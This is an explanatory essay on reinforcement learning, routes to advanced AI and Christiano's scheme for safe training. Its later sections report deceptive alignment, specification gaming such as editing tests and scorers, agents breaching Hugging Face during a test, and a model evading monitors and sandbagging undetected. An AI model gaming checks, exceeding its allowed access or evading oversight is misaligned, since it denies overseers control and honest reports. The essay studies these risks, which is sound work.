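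This shows that a model can gain new abilities while its total falls, but not how large those abilities are. A model with a 0.2 percent chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably only very hard. The team's training method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, a gain of three problems out of 30, whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7 percent. On the other three tests, the gain was at most 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues also warn that they used only one training set and models of about one size.

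In 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that after unusually long reinforcement learning, the model in their ProRL project solved problems that the base model failed to solve however often it tried. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept expanding what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but the gains levelled off on others.

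Byrnes doubts that this proves the model learned anything fundamentally new. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the chance for each step to 95 percent, the model will succeed 36 percent of the time, although it could already do every step occasionally. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes much the same process but calls the result a new ability, because the complete solution was previously out of reach. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Either way, training a model to solve the whole problem is much easier when it can already do each step some of the time than when it can't do any of them.

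Experiments on combining skills help separate the two cases. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved skills that a model practised separately, for example raising accuracy from 6 to 22 percent on a pattern-matching task. But it did not help with problems that combined finding common divisors with finding the roots of polynomials, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model first learned from examples that joined two calculations. Reinforcement learning then taught it to handle chains of three to five calculations. Without the two-part examples, the model made no progress, even though it knew each calculation. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

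*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems, which raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that, with the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

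Studies of the networks' internals give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning builds new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of activation, that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but were clearly connected with it by the end. The paper interprets these as abilities built from scratch during training, though a feature could have existed earlier and served another purpose. Byrnes cites another study, which concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has.

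The interpretation that best fits these results comes from a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Reinforcement learning makes a base model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and may produce something new when a problem is just beyond its reach. None of these studies shows reinforcement learning building extensive skills far from what the base model knew, though it did build extensive skills in networks that learned Go or Dota 2 from random weights. But most of the studies used much smaller models than the leading ones and trained them for much less time.

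### Byrnes on imitation

Byrnes goes further and argues that language models still owe most of their abilities to imitation. In his invented example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 percent. Imitation doubles the chance 322 times and reinforcement learning about 10 times, though users will mostly notice the last 10 doublings.

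Byrnes also cites the way models reason. Imitation makes a model write like the people it learned from. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing in it keeps the reasoning readable. If it had transformed these models, Byrnes would expect their reasoning to look like a string of random words from many languages. Their reasoning has some oddities, but people can still mostly read it.

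One commenter replied that readable reasoning can hide new ways of thinking, just as a mathematician's notes use familiar words even when the idea behind them came from a vague intuition that no words capture. Byrnes agreed that a model could contain some new ideas of this kind, but not that it could have changed completely. He compared a teenager in her first number theory class with the expert she becomes years later, whose notes she could not have understood at the start.

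Other commenters asked why companies would devote a fifth of their training compute to reinforcement learning if it mattered so little. One reason is that pretraining has reached diminishing returns. By one commenter's estimate, ten times as much computation removes only about 11 percent of the remaining avoidable error. Byrnes calls reinforcement learning a small change to the model that greatly improves the things companies care about, and he never claimed it was unimportant in practice.

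The strongest evidence against Byrnes is probably the mathematics of 2026, since a disproof of Erdős's conjecture could not have been copied from a textbook. Byrnes answers that mathematicians could soon understand the new argument because it used concepts they already had, whereas AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human chess and Go knowledge in three days without starting from any of it. He says he has yet to see a language model use verifiable rewards to master a field far from anything people have thought about, which would be a good test of his view. Until someone runs that test, he seems right about where the models' knowledge comes from. His argument does less to settle what deserves credit for a long proof, where the last few doublings determine whether the model succeeds at all.

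### The bet on experience

Silver and Sutton hope to replace human data as the main source of AI's ability. Their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that good human data is limited, and that AI can't discover what people don't yet know by imitating them. As The Decoder explains, they want agents that learn for months or years from the results of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant. People's opinions could also count if they reflected real consequences, such as how a cake tasted.

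The agents would also learn world models, which predict the results of actions, and plan with them, so the programme is not model-free. Its most impressive recent example, AlphaProof, used human proofs and a programmed tree search. It therefore shows that experience can add a great deal to human knowledge, but not that experience is enough without that knowledge.

Sutton's own design, OaK, is also model-based. The name stands for "options and knowledge", where an option is a skill that lasts many steps, such as walking to a door. An OaK agent would set itself subgoals, learn an option for reaching each one, learn to predict where each option leads, and plan with those predictions. All its knowledge would come from experience, but people would supply the planning procedure. Sutton has presented OaK as a research vision, and it needs networks that keep learning reliably for as long as they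 run.

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* quotes his aim of an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, including four from DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, worked on AlphaStar and will run reinforcement learning. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

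Of the well-funded projects, this is the closest to Christiano's route, since Silver wants to avoid imitating human data. It may not be model-free, though, because his essay with Sutton puts so much emphasis on world models. It also has no product yet, and the best evidence for its approach is still the record of AlphaZero and similar programs in games.

### World models, symbols and more scaling

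LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models using an approach called JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. JEPA predicts a compressed description of the next image, leaving out details such as how each leaf on a tree moves, whereas a video generator predicts every pixel. An agent could use JEPA to simulate several actions and choose the one with the best predicted result, so this approach is model-based too. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, which Meta developed while LeCun worked there, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. So far, such planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

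Other world models are also at an early stage. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a world that an agent can explore, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose systems to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019.

A few companies are returning to the kind of design that Christiano contrasted with learning alone. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, founded Unreasonable Labs to combine language models with symbolic procedures because he doubts that language models alone can invent truly new concepts. The company says its system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar proposal that looked passable to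 them, though neither is an engineer. The example therefore doesn't show that the symbolic part was necessary.

The remaining bet is to continue with the current recipe, which has achieved by far the most. Its supporters can point out that a network may learn a world model without being explicitly trained to. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its activations represented the board. But good predictions don't guarantee a good model of the world. Another network learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, even though its internal map was full of impossible routes.

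Even people who run the largest projects are unsure that scaling will be enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to look for new architectures.

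## Why this route is hard to make safe

Christiano had reasons for studying learning first that did not depend on his forecast. In the comments on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, he wrote that learning was already the dominant component of powerful AI, which made it more urgent and easier to study. He also thought it posed a much harder safety problem than the other techniques, and he got stuck on learning when he tried to analyse alternatives such as evolution or brain-like designs.

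A reader asked why learning had to be aligned if a larger system could use it as a well-understood part. Christiano answered that it should be "benign / corrigible" in either case. A corrigible system helps people stay in control of it, even if it doesn't share all their values. Work on aligning learning would therefore still be useful if his forecast was wrong and a hybrid came first.

He hoped for a safe version of each important ingredient of AI and a safe way to combine them. He contrasted this with the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. In his caricature, MIRI believed that "learning will lead to doom", so researchers need a different approach altogether. If that were true, learning would have no safe version to combine with the other ingredients.

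Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warn in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that trained networks might develop aims of their own, but say that nobody understands the problem well enough to know whether it is easy or very difficult. MIRI supported this well-known paper, but that doesn't make it the institute's official position. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was much more pessimistic. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, recalls on his website TurnTrout that Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" was among the prominent predictions of doom from reinforcement learning.

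### The 2017 training scheme

In March 2017 Christiano described a general strategy for making model-free reinforcement learning safe. ALBA was one way of carrying it out. The strategy starts with a benign overseer, such as a person who means no harm, and goes through a cycle:

1. The system learns a reward from the overseer's judgements and uses it to train an agent. The agent is less capable than the overseer but much faster.
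2. The training also has to be robust, which means that the agent stays harmless in situations unlike those it trained on, even if it becomes useless there.
3. The overseer works with the agent to make better decisions than either could alone. For example, a person might spend an hour on one decision and put thousands of questions to the agent in that time.
4. This slower but stronger combination becomes the overseer for the next agent.

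Each round of training loses some ability, so the collaboration has to gain more than that. The argument for safety is by induction. If a harmless overseer always trains a harmless agent, and adding a harmless agent always leaves the combination harmless, then every agent in the series is harmless.

Small errors could break the induction. Suppose the agent gives a harmful answer once in a million questions, and a single harmful answer ruins a decision. An overseer who asks a thousand questions per decision will go wrong about once in a thousand decisions. If the next agent inherits that error rate, the next overseer will go wrong in about 63 percent of its decisions. Christiano recognised that errors might grow exponentially from round to round and that the scheme might need changes to prevent this.

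He also wanted the safe version to cost little more than ordinary training, since developers might otherwise not use it. He estimated the extra cost as

(extra training) + (overseer calls per agent call) × (cost of the overseer relative to the agent)

He hoped for, but had not measured, an extra training cost of around 20 percent, for example 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%. The first 10 percent is for reward learning and robustness. The other 10 percent is for consulting the overseer once every 10,000 times the agent runs, with each consultation costing as much as 1,000 runs. If the system had to consult the overseer once every hundred runs, the extra cost would be 1,010 percent, and the safe version would cost about eleven times as much as the ordinary one.

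Training a series of agents could also be expensive, since ten full training runs would cost ten times as much as one. But if each agent took only a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier agents together would add just 25 percent to the cost of the last one (20 + 4 + 0.8 and so on). Christiano thought a more practical version might train a single agent that also helps to judge its own behaviour. But the agent might learn to manipulate the reward, and the manipulated reward would then encourage more manipulation. The overseer could guard against this by sometimes judging without the agent's help, or with the help of an older version.

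He gave the strategy a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually training benign agents as capable as the best model-free ones. He called the scheme extremely incomplete, and his greatest technical doubt was whether training could be robust enough. The scheme covers only the parts of a system that learn end to end. He thought model-based reinforcement learning with extensive planning was a likely obstacle, a less optimistic view than the one he gave a reader in the comments under Taylor's post.

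### A wrong score and a wrong aim

The first two steps of the cycle address different failures. Learning the reward from an overseer is meant to get the score right, while robustness is meant to make the agent behave well in situations where it was never scored.

If the score is wrong, a program can score well without doing what people wanted. Byrnes describes a student who evolved programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program chose moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that scores are often wrong because people reward what they believe will lead to their goal as well as the goal itself. For example, if the maze's builders give the robot a point for every junction it passes, expecting this to bring it closer to the exit, it may learn to go back and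 forth between two junctions forever.

Even if the score is right, training may produce a program that aims at something else. Hubinger and colleagues call a program an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. If training produces an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Outer alignment means that the score matches what people want, and inner alignment means that the program's own objective matches the score.

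Their main example is a maze in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a door. If every door in training is red, an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things get the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent will still navigate well, but it will go to the red objects, which earn nothing.

Better data may not be enough to fix this. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But training selects agents by their behaviour, and an agent that aims to press the button behaves exactly like one that aims to light the lamp.

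A simpler aim can also take less computation to pursue. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people mostly care about things like food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain takes much less computation. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy, but they think training could favour simpler substitute aims in neural networks for the same reason.

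They also use a simple model to explain why training might produce optimisers in the first place. Suppose training can supply P bits of selection in total, and the program will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. If the program does x bits of searching by itself in each situation, and training has to spend f(x) bits to create that ability, each situation benefits from

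(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Take P as 1,000 and f(x) as 10x, which are invented values. With five situations, each bit of search gains one bit but takes away two bits of direct tuning, so training does better to store rules of thumb. With a hundred situations, a program without search gets 10 bits per situation, while one that does 50 bits of search gets 55.

A complete AI would have to deal with an enormous variety of situations, so by this model, training favors learned search more strongly as systems get closer to complete AI. The model's assumptions are questionable, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, and a limit on running time would make learned search less favored. But the planning inside the Sokoban networks shows that networks can learn to search.

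The most worrying version is deceptive alignment. A capable program with the wrong aim might understand that it is in training and behave well so that training doesn't change its aim. Its good behaviour would then be no evidence that it would keep behaving well after training.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", also on TurnTrout, disputed many researchers' assumption that a very capable reinforcement learner would pursue reward itself, for example by seizing control of whatever produces it. His argument, which applies to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, is that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not have anything to do with reward.

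Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations just before the reward are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens them. The robot may later learn that pressing the button changes its policy, but Turner sees no reason why it should want to press it. If its aim is to put rubbish away, pressing the button could interfere with that, because the robot might come to care about the button instead.

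Turner argues that training that selects agents for earning a lot of reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, just as natural selection favoured genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably comes with it. In the maze with red doors, that includes reaching doors and reaching red things. Turner thinks the theorems guaranteeing that some reinforcement learners converge on the policy with the highest reward don't apply, because their conditions require far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

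*When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that, because of meta-learning, Turner's claim fails even for model-free policy gradients. The network that learned to switch towards whichever slot machine paid did, in a sense, pursue reward. But Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. With slot machines, winning the reward is the task, so the example can't show which the network would choose.

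Turner has since corrected a different part of his argument, the assumption that an agent would begin training without any knowledge of reward. A pretrained language model has already learned what reward is, and its training text probably included the idea that clever AIs try to get it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. His original argument fits Christiano's route better than it fits today's systems, because a network that starts from random weights hasn't been trained on any text. This is only slightly reassuring, since the network could still acquire some other aim that nobody wanted.

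Turner also distinguishes reward-seeking from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into its code. In Anthropic's "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" experiment, researchers gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner takes this low rate as support for his view. But he concedes that nobody can reliably test why a model did something, and that a model may write about "getting higher reward" and only mean doing well.

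### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Specification gaming is common. NIST, the US standards agency, cites observations by the research organisation METR that models changed tests or scoring code, or found the answers used to check their work. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan measured such behaviour in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce it a lot, but 25 scenarios can't show how a model behaves in all other situations. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself, though it developed some new tests with Nvidia.

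A model that learns to cheat may also misbehave in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. It reports that this kind of cheating led to some misaligned behaviours, and it tests for deception on three datasets. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o models to cheat and measured an activation pattern that was strong in broadly misaligned models. The pattern was stronger in the cheating models than in models trained on secure code, but weaker than in models trained on bad advice and bad code. Learning to cheat therefore seems to do less damage than learning from plainly harmful examples.

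A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they coordinated on a message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) describes the early explanation, which was that the agents were trying to steal solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' records for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

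One might expect this behaviour from systems that have learned that scores matter. But it doesn't show whether the agents care about the score itself or about something the score brings, or which part of their training was responsible. METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents by tracing the agents' motives back to the conditions of training and use.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and restricted it to one week of a two-month incident. The investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected them. Wijk told reporters that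 the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning.

Christiano's scheme also relies on people using AI assistants to judge other AI systems. He discussed manipulation by an agent that corrupts its own reward, but METR's experience shows that an assistant can fail simply by believing what it reads. An overseer who trains the next agent on such an assistant's judgements would reward persuasive explanations of bad behaviour.

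Overseers can also read a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. The model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

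OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The two findings are compatible because the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it. But a low number of flags is less reassuring when a model has become better at avoiding them.

The network's design may also affect safety. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more reasoning before they produce any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

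A policy trained from random weights on a score alone would not have learned from people to reason in readable words, so its developers might have to study its plans with tools such as probes. In Sokoban, researchers knew they were looking for routes on a grid. Finding an unfamiliar aim in a network that acts in the whole world would be much harder.

Readable reasoning can also reveal that a model is thinking about its own training. Zvi, in *Misaligned!*, quotes Apollo Research's finding that in one or two of every thousand runs, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reasoned unprompted about how its actions might affect its later behaviour through training. In the reasoning Apollo describes, the model considered that training might reinforce a misaligned action, which is a reason to behave well. But a deceptively aligned model would need to think in much the same way, and Apollo could notice this reasoning only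 because it was in words.

### Whether programmed search or logic would be safer

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that programmed search could help with inner alignment. If builders supply a powerful search, training is less likely to create another one inside the network. Builders could also train a component to predict the reward and have the search use its predictions. Training would then select that component for accurate predictions, instead of selecting a whole agent for behaviour that happens to score well. But the predictions can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A component that has only seen red doors may predict a reward for anything red, and the search will look for the best route to it.

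Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning and planning are both dangerous ways to choose actions, whether used separately or together. Both need a reward or objective that people write as code, and he thinks nobody knows how to write one about the real world that would have good results if a powerful system ruthlessly maximised it. For example, an AI rewarded whenever its supervisor presses an "approve" button might be helpful, or it might kidnap the supervisor's children to make sure the supervisor keeps pressing it.

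A learned judge has a similar problem to written code, because a strong search will find the cases where the judge is wrong. More search therefore increases the harm from a bad objective as well as the benefit from a good one. The Stratego program Ataraxos, for example, played much worse when nothing stopped its search from exploiting quirks in its own network.

Turner argues that agents don't necessarily maximise reward, but Byrnes thinks an agent can have a mixture of aims, make mistakes and want something other than its reward, and still be dangerous if it plans well and doesn't care about people. He acknowledges that much of the opposing argument is about model-free policy gradients without planning, but he doesn't expect people to build AGI that way. He thinks a solution probably exists, because he regards the human brain as a system of reinforcement learning and planning, and people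 often care about each other. Natural selection found the innate drives behind this care, but he thinks a comparable search would be impractical for engineers.

Byrnes mostly exempts today's language models from his warning because they get their behaviour mainly from imitating people, though he suspects that reinforcement learning makes them somewhat more ruthless. If he is right, the pretraining that separates current systems from Christiano's route is also a large part of why they are safer. His evidence that ruthlessness is the default comes mostly from small systems in simple environments, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a complete AI, and projects that want to replace human data with experience would be the first to test this.

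A logic engine can give firmer guarantees, but only about things that someone has stated formally. It might prove that a program never writes outside a certain folder, but there is no agreed formal statement of "do not mislead the person in charge" for it to prove. A proof checker used in training provides a score that is very hard to cheat, but a network that scores perfectly could still have learned the wrong aim. Hybrids such as AlphaProof also contain large trained networks, which their builders would have to make safe.
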